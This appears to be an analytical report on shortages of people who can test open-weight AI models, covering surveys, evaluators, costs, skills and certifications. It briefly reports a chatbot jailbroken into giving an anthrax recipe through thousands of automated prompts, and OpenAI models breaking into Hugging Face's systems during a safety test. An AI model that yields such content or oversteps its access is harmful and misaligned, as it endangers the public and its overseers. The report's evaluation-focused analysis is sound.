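- 37% track precision, the share of the tool's alerts that turn out to be real threats.
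- 25% track recall, the share of real threats that the tool catches.
- 17% formally track the false-positive rate, the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags.

Suppose there are 100 real threats and a tool raises 50 alerts, 45 of which are correct. Its precision is 90%, but its recall is only 45%. A team that measured only precision would think the tool was excellent, even though it missed more than half of the threats. Estimating how often a help-desk model gives bad answers takes similar reasoning, in a subject that security staff know less well.

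The 75% who don't calculate recall may still have the skill to do it. To calculate recall, a team has to know about the attacks that the tool missed, and it often doesn't. Teams could plant harmless imitation attacks and count how many the tool catches, but that takes time. Still, about two-thirds of practitioners said that an AI security tool had misled them at least once in the past year, so they have good reason to measure errors.

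Fifty-four percent of the practitioners also said there were no established frameworks for AI audits, about the same as in 2025 (52%). NIST had published its draft guide to benchmark testing by then, but it covers only part of an audit. There may be a real lack of standards, or the existing guidance may not have reached the people who would use it.

### How sponsors shape the numbers

Most of these surveys come from organisations that sell something to the people they survey. Their reports tend to recommend it.

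| Sponsor | What it sells | What its report emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation, with the training company KodeKloud | Courses | Training existing staff |
| SANS | Courses | Developing the workforce as an immediate need |
| Pentera | Automated security testing | Building expertise and testing whether security controls work |
| SandboxAQ | Security software | New defences designed for AI |

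A survey's sponsor can get a favourable result without making anything up, because it chooses the respondents and writes the list of possible answers. The respondents may be its customers or people already interested in the subject. All 536 practitioners in the SANS survey, for instance, worked for organisations that were using AI or planning to. A problem that isn't on the list of answers won't appear in the results.

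Headlines can exaggerate the result further. BetaNews's headline describes 6% of organisations as having "AI protection in place", but the 6% are those with a "comprehensive, AI-native security strategy". Organisations that protect their AI with ordinary firewalls and access controls have some protection too.

Figures from a sponsor with a commercial interest can still be right, and some agree with evidence from people who have less to gain. Pentera found that 75% of security chiefs relied on existing security controls to protect AI, while 11% had tools designed for the purpose. Zeltser and Yu found the same pattern in their survey, where general-purpose tools came first and AI-specific products last. They promote their own AI security framework and a catalogue of products, but this result is unlikely to help sell those products. Surveys without a commercial motive can also have weaknesses,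 such as the 3% response rate to the UK government's survey.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because IANS, Pentera and SandboxAQ surveyed senior leaders, who may think their organisations do more than they do. SANS asked leaders and practitioners the same question, and 50% of leaders said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners. Only 57 leaders answered, so chance could explain some of the difference. Bromiley suggests that either the programmes exist mainly on paper or the two groups mean different things by "formal".

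Sponsors therefore have a reason to make skills look scarce, while leaders may make their own organisations look more capable than they are. Nobody has measured either bias, so there is no sound way to correct for them. Multiplying the published percentages wouldn't give a sound estimate either, because they come from different samples and count different things. The evidence suggests that only a minority of organisations using AI have tested it, and that even fewer could properly test an open model's behaviour, but it isn't enough to estimate how many could.

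To measure this skill directly, researchers could give staff at a random sample of organisations a small open model with known faults, such as a weakened safeguard and a tendency to misquote a policy, and count how many of the faults they found in a week. This would be much more expensive than a questionnaire, and organisations might not want to take part, but it would avoid relying on people to judge a skill they may not have.

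Many organisations already rely on others to check their AI. In the SANS survey, 69% said they ran AI-specific assessments of their suppliers, yet 47% of the same group trusted suppliers to manage their own AI risks without an audit. An organisation that downloads an open model and runs it itself has no supplier to rely on, so if its staff can't test the model, it has to find outside help.

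## Are there enough specialist evaluators to do it for them?

An organisation that can't test an open model itself could hire a specialist evaluator, a person or body whose main work is testing AI models. There are far too few evaluators to test every open model in use, though there may be enough to test the most popular ones. Many of the best-known evaluators also spend much of their time on new models from a few large companies.

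### Who tests models for a living

The UK's AI Security Institute is one of the largest government teams. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the institute's staff at roughly 100 in May and described four of its experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused their direct requests but gave a recipe after a custom program sent it thousands of prompts. The institute's red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest model in about six hours. The institute's *About* page lists its funding as £66 million a year, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million in October.

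CAISI, the American centre that tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models, is much smaller, with a staff of roughly 30, according to Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at about an eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at a little over a sixth. The difference is probably due to a $10 million loan spread over two years, which adds $5 million this year to CAISI's regular budget of $10 million.

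CAISI has lost staff and has no permanent director, and the government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of its senior officials will move there. According to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 still came out in July, but in November ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, which would leave a hospital choosing a model without its new test results.

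METR and Apollo Research are two of the best-known evaluators outside government. METR is an American nonprofit with a 2025 budget of around $8.2 million, according to Impala's charity data page, *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*. It has since raised $71 million, according to a CNBC report summarised on the job site Simplify. Apollo, whose researchers noticed GLM-5.3 reasoning about its own training, used to be part of a nonprofit. In January it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and said demand for its work was growing quickly (Apollo Research, 2026). One of its job adverts, *Apollo Research AI safety evals is hiring across evals*, describes testing models from the major AI companies every couple of weeks.

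Academics invent many of the evaluation methods. Carnegie Mellon University, for example, developed a benchmark of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. The British and American institutes used it to test Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But academics generally choose their own research questions, and few would want to spend a month assessing the AI on an insurer's help desk.

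### Commercial firms

An insurer looking for outside help would more likely hire a commercial firm. For the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026), Ipsos and Perspective Economics searched company websites and records and found 111 firms that clearly offered to secure AI systems, up from 66 a year earlier. The 32 that specialise in AI security have an estimated 417 full-time-equivalent staff and £69.4 million in revenue. Their staff are equal to about 0.6% of the roughly 69,600 full-time equivalents in security roles across the British cybersecurity industry.

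Only 21% of the 111 firms, about 23, mention AI red-teaming or penetration testing on their websites. The websites don't show how well the firms do this work, and some of the growth may come from firms adding "AI" to existing services. But demand seems to be rising quickly. One firm with fewer than ten employees, which tests whether it can bypass AI systems' protections, told the researchers that it had one AI job last year and 14 or 15 this year.

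These firms mostly sell security services. The researchers sorted the firms' services into seven categories, and none includes testing whether a model gives customers correct answers about their insurance.

### How many evaluators are there?

No published figure covers specialist evaluators alone. The nearest ones count different groups, and adding them together would count some people twice.

| Group | Size | What the figure counts |
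|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Over 100 | Technical staff |
| CAISI, 2026 | About 30 | All staff |
| British firms specialising in AI security, late 2025 | 417 | Full-time equivalents, whether or not they test models |
| Technical AI safety research worldwide, 2025 | About 600 | Full-time equivalents, whether or not they test models |

The last figure comes from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which counts staff at a list of known organisations and estimates that the number has doubled since 2022. The figure is probably too low as a count of safety researchers, because a reader named organisations that the list had missed. It is also a poor count of evaluators, because many safety researchers don't test models for anyone.

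As a rough estimate, suppose the world has 1,000 specialist evaluators, each working 46 weeks a year, and a basic test of one model takes two of them two weeks. Together they could do 11,500 tests a year.

- Testing the 97,940 Hugging Face models in Erfan and colleagues' study of AI bills of materials would take them about eight and a half years.
- Testing the 200 or so models that account for nearly half of all downloads would take 17 people about a year.
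- If 20,000 organisations each wanted one model tested for their own use every year, the evaluators could serve a little over half of them.

The figures of 1,000 evaluators, two weeks and 20,000 organisations are guesses, but the conclusion would hold even if they were far off. There are enough evaluators to test the popular original models in a general way, but far too few to test the modified copies and probably too few to test each organisation's own installation.

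### Less time and higher costs

Evaluators are already struggling to keep up with the large companies' models. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often had to share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit.

Testing is also getting more expensive, because harder tests need more computing power and some need information that isn't public. One company asked the testing firm EquiStamp to build a tougher benchmark from serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said the firm would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments for these flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. At those prices, the flaws for a 20-flaw benchmark would cost $1 million to $2 million,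 not including the cost of running it.

More evaluators wouldn't solve all of this. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers face short deadlines and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily, so they have to stay on good terms with the companies. This problem mostly disappears with an open model, which testers can download without permission and run as often as they can afford.

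Running an open model can also be cheap. The British institute estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with roughly $85 for two of Anthropic's closed models. Skilled people still have to design the simulation and interpret the results, so paying for their time is likely to be the main cost of testing an open model.

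### Competition for the same people

The AI companies being tested want to hire the same people. The New York Times reports that many of the British institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. The institute pays its staff up to £145,000, excluding senior leaders.

The AI Security Institute offers high pay for the civil service. Its August 2026 advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* lists a top salary of £145,000, made up of £74,605 in base pay and a "technical allowance" of £70,395. The government is nearly doubling the base pay to attract these people. The average advertised salary for core cybersecurity jobs in London was £70,200 in 2025. The institute's jobs may be more senior, but a gap this wide suggests that its recruits are scarcer than ordinary security staff.

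On the other hand, METR doesn't seem short of applicants. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) credits "strong interest from candidates" and generous donors for its success in hiring, including from top PhD programmes. So some talented people will take a testing job, at least when the employer has money and a mission they believe in. An insurer would struggle to offer the same sense of purpose.

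Large companies are now creating more demand for evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

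This kind of work takes many people per company. Apollo Research argues that testing only the finished model is not enough, because some failures happen earlier. It cites an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test. It also describes a pilot at OpenAI that involved six evaluators for four months. If they worked full time, that was two years of one person's work, or 23 to 26 times as much as the basic test in the calculation above allows, depending on whether a working year is 46 or 52 weeks.

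In the short run, evaluators who take these jobs have less time for anyone else's models. The effect may be smaller than it looks, because part of the new auditors' work will be checking companies' internal controls, which ordinary auditing firms could do. Over several years, the extra money should draw more people into the field. But they will presumably work for whoever is paying, and very little of the money comes from organisations that download open models.

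### Who pays to test a free model?

A company that sells access to a closed model has customers to reassure and revenue to pay for testing. The developer of an open model may test it before release, but earns nothing directly from most of the people who download it. After release, everyone who uses the model would benefit from a good independent test, but each would prefer that someone else pay for it.

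Suppose a test costs $100,000, and the results would be worth $1,000 to each of 500 companies. The test is worth $500,000 in total, but no single company will pay $100,000 for it. The companies could share the cost, but they would first have to find one another, and any company that refused to contribute could still read the published results. Economists call this a free-rider problem, and the usual solutions are taxes and charity.

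Governments and donors already pay for a good deal of testing. According to the British institute's advert, its cyber team evaluates open-weight models as well as the leading closed ones. METR gets most of its money from donors and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses their models free of charge. But governments and donors mostly want to know about catastrophic risks, such as models helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and have little reason to pay for tests of a model used on an insurance help desk.

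The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body that would fund and accredit evaluators. It overstates the problem by arguing that safety claims rest entirely on tests by AI companies or firms they select, since government institutes also test models. But the proposal would at least separate the people who pay for a test from those who want a good result.

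Modified copies of models are the least likely to get funding for safety testing. A person who merges two models on a home computer has no testing budget, a government institute has no reason to pick that copy out of millions, and the original developer can't be expected to pay for testing changes it didn't make. Any testing is therefore left to the organisation that downloads the copy.

### How far open models lag behind

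Evaluators get some warning of what open models will soon be able to do, because closed models can usually do it first. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measured the delay. The institute tested open and closed models in the same way, matched each open model with the closed model that performed most like it, and compared their release dates.

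The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from some a data analyst might manage to some that need more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours in total. The institute ran it ten times for most models and counted the steps completed.

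| Open model | Short tasks | Simulated network attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6: 4 months behind | Level with Opus 4.5: just under 7 months behind |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with Opus 4.5: 5 months behind | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

The institute's headline figure is a lag of four to seven months, down from a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. That figure understates how far behind DeepSeek's model was on the network attack, where it lagged by more than seven months. But the institute considers that test weaker evidence because the institute has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

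The institute estimated in February that the length of cyber task the best models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader could handle tasks about 55% as long, and a model seven months behind about 36% as long.

The lag may also have changed since then. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large gains in April 2026, and the institute warns that its results don't predict how soon open models will match them. In the later joint test, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leading American models.

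The lag between closed and open models gives evaluators time to prepare. When a dangerous ability appears in a closed model, they can write tests for it and have them ready when an open model catches up. But they can't test the open model itself before its public release unless the developer gives them early access.

An ordinary deployer can wait for the results, but a newer model may be out by the time they arrive. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, CAISI published its assessment in July, and by September Anthropic's researchers were reporting on GLM-5.3. An insurer that read CAISI's assessment and then spent two months on its own tests would have finished around the time the next version appeared. It could keep using the version it had tested, but it would have to start testing again if it wanted the new one.

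## How do the two shortages differ?

The two shortages overlap because checking a model's files is mostly ordinary security work, but testing how the model behaves mostly isn't. Researchers know much less about how many people can do that testing than about the supply of security workers. The training times in the table are rough estimates because nobody seems to have measured how long it takes to learn to assess a model.

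| | General cybersecurity shortage | Shortage of people who can assess open models |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers measure it | Surveys of staffing needs, job adverts, pay, official employment counts | Survey questions about "AI skills", and a few about whether anyone has tested the organisation's AI |
| Quality of the data | Rough, but with several years of figures | Poor, as no known survey asks about assessing open models |
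| Main cause | Disputed: too few skilled candidates or too little money | Disputed: skills, methods or priorities |
| Training time | About a year for a first job, many years for an expert | Days or weeks for security staff to learn most file checks; probably years to learn behavioural testing from scratch |
| Settled job roles | Mostly | Hardly any |
| How fast knowledge dates | Slowly for the basics, quickly for particular flaws and attacks | Slowly for statistics, within months for particular models and jailbreaks |
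| Can one expert's work serve many organisations? | Partly, but each network needs its own defences | Yes for a general test of a popular model, much less for a modified copy or one organisation's use of it |

The estimate that it takes a year to prepare for a first security job comes from an American apprenticeship that combines 15 weeks of intensive training with nine months of paid work. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), the full report behind the AI Workforce Consortium's advert figures, describes the programme.

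Only some of what a model tester knows dates quickly. The reasoning about 300 clean answers will still be correct in ten years, but a tester who had learned only the publicly known hijacking attacks would have found nothing wrong with GLM-5.2. Teachers have trouble keeping up too. NIST's *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026), a set of webinar slides, describes how American academics wrote new study programmes on AI and security. Although they had only six months, they listed the speed of change in AI as a key challenge. Colleges that adopt the programmes have to renew their approval every five years.

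### Why the newer shortage is hard to count

Someone has to define a job before anyone can count its vacancies. In the United States, many employers and colleges describe security jobs using the NICE framework, which NIST maintains. The framework includes work roles, such as cybercrime investigation, each with a list of tasks and the knowledge and skills they require. It also includes competency areas, which list knowledge and skills but no tasks. AI security is a competency area, so the framework does not define it as a job.

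The definition has also changed. An earlier version, which CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reproduces on its website, covered securing AI against cyberattacks, containing it and countering its malicious use. In December 2025, NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* replaced this with the ability to understand AI systems and "use them in a secure manner", and added 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements. The old definition clearly covered an engineer who protects a company's models from attack, whereas the new one comes close to covering an office worker who is careful about what they type into a chatbot. Surveys using different versions would therefore count different people. Neither version mentions checking whether a model's answers are right.

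Under the plan in NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce*, the competency area comes first, and AI content will go into new or existing work roles later. But none of the work roles that NIST opened for comment until February 2026 was for AI. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (April 2026) added a role for managing supply chain risks in technology products. Somebody in that role might well check where a downloaded model came from, but probably wouldn't test how it behaves. NIST has some reason to be cautious, because a job description written too early could lock in the wrong tasks.

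The US defence department, which the government now calls the Department of War, has gone further by defining a role very close to the job of assessing a model. The role, *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist*, is one of 74 in the department's *Cyber Workforce Framework*, which builds partly on NICE. The specialist plans tests, chooses measures of risk, runs statistical hypothesis tests and attacks AI tools under realistic conditions. The role was still on the department's list in April 2026, according to slides from AFCEA (2026), an association for military communications and technology.

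An employer can describe a job without knowing how many people do it. The department's framework already described at least one AI job when GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the department had not completed all the steps needed to define and identify its AI workforce.

Counting is harder still where testing is a small part of several jobs. Suppose a security engineer, an actuary and a claims manager at the insurer each spend one day in ten testing the help-desk model. The insurer then has no one with "AI tester" in their job title, three people who test models, and 0.3 full-time equivalents. If the actuary leaves, the insurer will advertise for an actuary, and the loss of testing skill won't show up in any job statistics.

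Job adverts have the same problem. Among security adverts that involve AI agents, Cisco found that 27% listed AI red-teaming and 24% listed skills in model governance and evaluation. Some employers do want these skills, but an advert that lists red-teaming alongside Python and cloud security doesn't show how much of the job is red-teaming. The general cybersecurity workforce is also hard to define precisely, as the two very different British counts show, but it includes a large group of jobs that everyone would count.

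### Could employers retrain their security staff?

One view is that assessing open models is a new task for the security profession, as securing cloud services once was. If so, the shortage of assessors is part of the cybersecurity gap, and employers can close it by retraining their existing staff.

The file checks support this view, since a competent security team can learn most of them quickly. The market for outside help also supports it. For DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 50 companies that sell AI security services in Britain. The companies most often mentioned penetration testing, a traditional security skill that some had adapted to attack a model's behaviour.

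Supporters can also point to ISC2's (2026) May survey of 856 security professionals who use AI at work. Of those surveyed, 62% did not believe AI had reduced the need for foundational cybersecurity skills, and 26% believed it had.

This is weaker support than it seems. ISC2 asked about AI as a tool for security work, and a skill can remain necessary without being enough for a different task. An accountant who becomes a fraud investigator still needs accounting, but must also learn to interview suspects. The respondents, like ISC2, also had a reason to defend the value of those skills. Perhaps more surprisingly, a quarter of them thought AI had made the basics less necessary.

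Other answers in the survey are more relevant to testing. Over the past year, 63% of respondents had spent more time reviewing or validating AI outputs, and 89% had seen AI recommendations lead to incorrect outcomes at their organisation. Security staff are therefore getting plenty of practice at doubting AI, but they are mostly judging one answer at a time, in a subject they know. That is a different skill from estimating a failure rate across thousands of customers' questions.

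### Is it a shortage of machine learning and statistics?

If those are the missing skills, this shortage is separate, and filling every security vacancy would do little to reduce it. DoD's description of the AI testing job fits this view quite well. Of its 67 core requirements, eight cover general knowledge of cybersecurity, networks, risk management and cloud computing. A few more concern AI security, but most are about testing, statistics and how AI systems work.

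The new American study programmes make a similar division. According to NIST's slides, "AI for Cybersecurity" has three core units of its own, two of them on networks. "Security of AI" has six, including advanced mathematics, deep learning and adversarial learning, which covers how attackers fool models and how to resist them. By July 2026, ten institutions had approval to teach "AI for Cybersecurity" and three had approval to teach "Security of AI", with one university in both groups.

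The more mathematical programme may be harder to staff, which would be a sign of scarcity. But the numbers are tiny, the programmes date only from 2025, and "AI for Cybersecurity" was easier to add because it was designed to complement existing security courses. Even "Security of AI" doesn't guarantee that graduates are trained testers, because students take one of two optional units, and those who don't choose the one covering model evaluation can finish without studying it in any depth.

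Some organisations already have people with the statistical skill to test a model, such as an insurer's actuaries or a hospital's medical statisticians, but these people may never have heard that anyone needs it done. These organisations might lack only someone who knows how to run the model and save its answers, so it would be inaccurate to call theirs a shortage of statistical skill.

The defence department's job description lists knowledge of the organisation's core business only as an additional requirement, but for a help desk that knowledge is essential. The view that testing needs different skills from security is therefore convincing, but machine learning and statistics are only some of the skills testing needs, and it is less clear that these two are scarce everywhere.

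### Are the methods missing?

More people won't help much if nobody knows how to do the work. The British government asked a team led by Lancaster University to look for blind spots in research on AI security. As Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research* explains, the team identified more than 9,100 sources from the peer-reviewed literature since 2020 and sorted them by theme. It found five areas that needed more research:

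- how to verify the integrity of the data that AI systems use, including training data
- how to secure the infrastructure that generative AI and agents run on
- how to protect users who rely on false or malicious output, and protect systems from their users
- how outside developers build and train their models, and what this means for security
- how to dispose of an AI system safely

The first and fourth of these matter most for open models. An insurer can't solve the problem by hiring if no expert can reliably verify what a model's training data contained.

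A second British review, *A study of cybersecurity literature on open-source software and AI* (Vasudevan, Piazza and colleagues, 2026), focused on open-source software and open-source AI. Only 43 of the 14,561 academic records the team screened met its criteria, though that share (0.3%) depends on how widely the team searched. The review found significant gaps in the research, especially on how developers of open-source AI govern their projects before release.

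Practitioners seem to lack agreed methods too. DSIT's report found that AI security companies often relied on their own tests and agreed less on methods than companies that secure ordinary software. If companies test the same model in different ways, customers can't easily compare the findings, and trainees have no standard procedure to learn.

Cisco's report takes the opposite position, that the standards exist but organisations lack the workforce to apply them. Its examples include NIST's framework for managing AI risk, an international standard for AI management and two public catalogues of threats. These would help an insurer assign responsibility and list likely attacks, but they don't provide a way to find a backdoor with an unknown trigger. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a method.

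The two reviews also have limits as evidence. A gap in the literature may mean that a problem is too hard, or just that few people have worked on it. The Lancaster team focused on peer-reviewed work and will have missed some of the newest methods, because AI researchers often publish online long before peer review. Academics who review a field also nearly always conclude that it needs more research.

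A lack of methods is a good explanation for why testers can't rule out backdoors. But most security chiefs in the IANS survey hadn't tested their AI at all, and a lack of methods doesn't explain that well, since asking a model 300 questions and reading the answers requires no new method. Where methods are missing, more people could still help if they were researchers who might invent some.

### Is it money or priorities?

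Perhaps organisations could get their models tested but have chosen to spend their time and money on other things. The best evidence for this is in DSIT's survey. When AI security companies offered little or nothing in some area, they most often said that it wasn't a priority, that they didn't work in that sector or that clients weren't asking for it. None blamed cost or time. Asked what would encourage them to offer more, 71% chose substantially higher client demand and 51% chose legislation.

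This suggests that the supply of testing would grow if more customers wanted it. However, the survey is small, companies are likely to welcome more demand for a service they sell, and the question covered only non-financial support, which excludes subsidies. A company also might not find out how scarce good testers are until orders arrive and it tries to hire.

Cisco asked security leaders to name up to three areas for investment over the next two years. AI-powered defence was the most common choice, at 36%, while 25% chose investment in people.

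Some employers are cutting security staff while reporting skills gaps. *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey by the security company Barracuda in which 56% of respondents reported staff cuts linked to AI. The most common skills gap in the survey involved AI-related risks, and half of the respondents said security teams had to support growing digital operations without extra resources. The people who lost their jobs may not have had the missing skills, but an employer that wanted those skills badly could have retrained some of them.

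In *Hiring for the AI Era* (Coker, 2026), recruitment consultant Jeff Combs reports that many security professionals who had lost their jobs said their employers were cutting payroll to pay for AI. This account is second-hand and comes from people with reason to be bitter, but it is consistent with the survey.

In Pentera's survey, far more security leaders blamed a lack of expertise than a lack of budget. This is evidence that money isn't the main obstacle, but the main obstacle could still be priorities. A security chief who has a healthy budget and has never thought of testing the help-desk model wouldn't complain about the budget.

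### What would tell these explanations apart?

Giving people a small model with planted faults would measure their skill, and it could also separate these explanations if researchers compared several groups: security staff with no extra training, security staff after a two-week course, machine-learning specialists, and specialist evaluators. All of them would get paid time to look for the faults. The explanations predict different results:

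- If retraining is enough, security staff should find about as many faults after the course as the machine-learning specialists do.
- If machine learning and statistics are the missing skills, the specialists should remain well ahead.
- If the methods are missing, even the specialist evaluators should overlook many of the faults.
- If priorities are the problem, security staff with no extra training should do well as soon as somebody gives them the time.

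The answer would probably vary with the type of fault, which would be useful to know. Each group should also do part of the test with somebody who knows the business, to measure how much that knowledge helps.

The labour market could provide evidence more cheaply. If testers are scarce, vacancies should stay open for months and pay should rise. If testing is a low priority, there should be few vacancies. A new legal duty to test models would be especially informative. Testing companies' fees would probably jump at first, and if they stayed high for years, that would suggest that skilled people are hard to find or train.

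For now, retraining staff seems to be enough for most file checks, while the main obstacle to ruling out backdoors is a lack of methods. It is hard to tell whether scarce skills or low priorities limit testing of ordinary behaviour, such as wrong answers about insurance cover, because too few organisations have tried to hire or train a tester for anyone to know how difficult it is.

### Fewer places to start

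There are signs that beginners in either field are finding it harder to get started. From October 2025 to March 2026, security job adverts with a senior title in the G7 countries were up 65.0% on the same months a year earlier, while those with a junior title were up only 5.9%.

This contrast is less alarming than it looks. In Cisco's report, only 6.7% of security adverts had a senior title and 0.7% a junior one, so nearly 93% had neither. Since adverts overall grew by 9.5%, the rest must have grown by roughly 5.5% to 7%, depending on which period the shares describe. Junior adverts therefore grew about as fast as most others, and only senior adverts grew faster. Employers may also have relabelled some ordinary jobs as senior, and many entry-level jobs have a plain title such as "analyst".

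Reports from people in the profession are better evidence of a problem. In ISC2's July survey, 56% said AI had reduced the need for entry-level roles, but 53% believed it was creating new ones, so at least 9% agreed with both. Barracuda's respondents said AI-related cuts had fallen equally on entry-level and more senior jobs, which doesn't suggest that beginners are suffering most. SANS found that the share of organisations naming unclear career progression as an obstacle to hiring rose from 9% to 32% in a year. It also found that 55% of senior hires take six months or longer, so employers are competing for experienced people while doing little to produce more of them.

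The worry is mainly that beginners will lose the chance to learn. Kam Karaji, who directs cybersecurity for the National Football League, told Coker that beginners learn how systems behave and how attackers think by doing dull work such as sorting alerts and writing logs. AI now does much of that work. An employer that stops hiring beginners may not notice a problem for several years, until it needs someone experienced enough to overrule the AI.

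Beginners who do get a job may also be learning less. In September 2025, researchers met with ten practitioners from eight companies to discuss the security of software supply chains, the outside components and tools that go into a program. Rahman, Acar and colleagues (2026) report in *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* that participants worried about their junior engineers, many of whom relied on AI to write code and often lacked a basic understanding of networking, protocols and build systems, the tools that turn source code into a working program.

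Ten people's impressions are weak evidence, and experienced engineers have probably always complained about new ones. The juniors were also software developers, not trainee security staff. Still, part of an assessor's work on an open model requires the missing basics. An assessor can't decide which connections to block without understanding networking, and will struggle to check whether a compressed model matches the original without understanding build systems.

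Summit participants also suggested that only experienced developers should use AI agents for high-impact actions such as changing code, while juniors could use them for read-only tasks. This precaution is sensible, but it gives juniors less practice with the systems they will later have to supervise.

The lack of junior security jobs probably restricts the supply of general security experts more than the supply of model testers. Most senior security staff started in those jobs, but many testers arrive by other routes. METR recruits from PhD programmes, and actuaries learn statistics without working in security. Penetration testers are the main exception, since they usually learn the basics of security first. The more employers rely on retrained security staff to assess models, the more the lack of junior jobs will restrict the supply of testers too.

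The other routes may also be narrowing. An earlier study by the consortium, cited in Cisco's report, found that employers across information technology increasingly preferred experienced candidates. That would affect beginners in machine learning too, though the study doesn't show by how much.

AI could also create a new kind of entry-level job. Cisco's report recommends that junior staff do some basic tasks by hand and act as the main auditors of work produced by AI. This would teach them to look for a model's mistakes, which is good early training for a tester. But experienced staff would have to check their judgments, which takes time away from other work.

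Many employers seem to hope that beginners will arrive trained. The security leaders in Cisco's survey already wanted entry-level candidates with experience of AI agents, and 53% expected securing autonomous AI systems to be the top skill for such staff by 2030. Each employer has a reason to leave the training to others, because a beginner it trains may move to a competitor that didn't pay for the training.

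## Can training and certification close the gap?

Training can probably close the part of the gap that involves checking model files, because one five-day course already covers most of those checks. The courses and certificates available in late 2026 are weaker on behavioural testing, and hardly any list the statistics a tester needs to interpret the results. Employers also have little way of knowing whether a certificate holder can do the work.

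### Courses for security staff

SANS Institute's five-day course, *SEC545*, teaches security staff to protect applications built on language models. Students learn why pickle files are dangerous, how to scan and sign models, and what can go wrong when they download a model from Hugging Face or host one locally. Some of the 20 practical exercises use hosted services. In one, students fine-tune OpenAI's models without handling the weights. GIAC sells the matching exam, in which candidates use real security tools on virtual machines.

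The exam objectives for SecAI+, a certificate sold by the IT certification company CompTIA, cover model behaviour (CompTIA, 2025). Candidates have to know about evaluating models, testing guardrails (the filters and limits around a model) and auditing answers for accuracy and bias. The objectives also include poisoned models and supply chain attacks. They don't mention model file formats, hashes or signatures, though CompTIA says the list isn't exhaustive. About a quarter of the exam is on using AI for security work, which has little to do with assessing a model.

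ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors and security managers, offers two AI credentials. The one for security managers, AAISM, covers 22 tasks, most of them about policy, risk and oversight. One task is to "design and implement testing and vulnerability management of AI solutions", which could mean anything from updating software packages to red-teaming.

The other credential, AAIA, is for auditors. In its exam guide, ISACA (2025) gives 46% of the weight to AI operations and 21% to auditing tools and techniques. *ISACA Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA)*, from the training company Digicomp, lists testing methods for AI and audit sampling among the subtopics. Auditors sample because they can't check every invoice, and AI testers have much the same problem because they can't try every prompt.

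ISC2 is developing its own AI security certification. *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ISC2 wanted 3,000 volunteers for a pilot exam in December 2026 and could offer the actual exam from the first quarter of 2027. One of the exam's six subject areas is "AI threats, testing and lifecycle management". In the meantime, ISC2 offers a 16-hour certificate in AI strategy, which it launched last year (ISC2, 2025), and an AI Security Academy, which it opened on 16 November (ISC2, 2026).

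Penetration testers have more specialised options. OffSec's *Introducing OSAI* (2026) announced a course and certificate in AI red-teaming with a 24-hour challenge, and SANS Institute's *SEC536* covers penetration testing of AI systems. Buyers need to read the descriptions carefully, because the first day of another SANS course, described in SANS Institute's *SEC535 Brochure*, covers how attackers use AI to research and deceive their targets rather than how to attack a model.

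The table compares the published outlines of the five broader credentials. The ISC2 entries go by the titles of the exam's subject areas.

| Credential | File checks | Behavioural testing | Statistics of test results | Practice with open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANS Institute SEC545, with the GIAC exam | Yes: pickle, scanning, signing | Partly: prompt injection, moderation | Not listed | Some |
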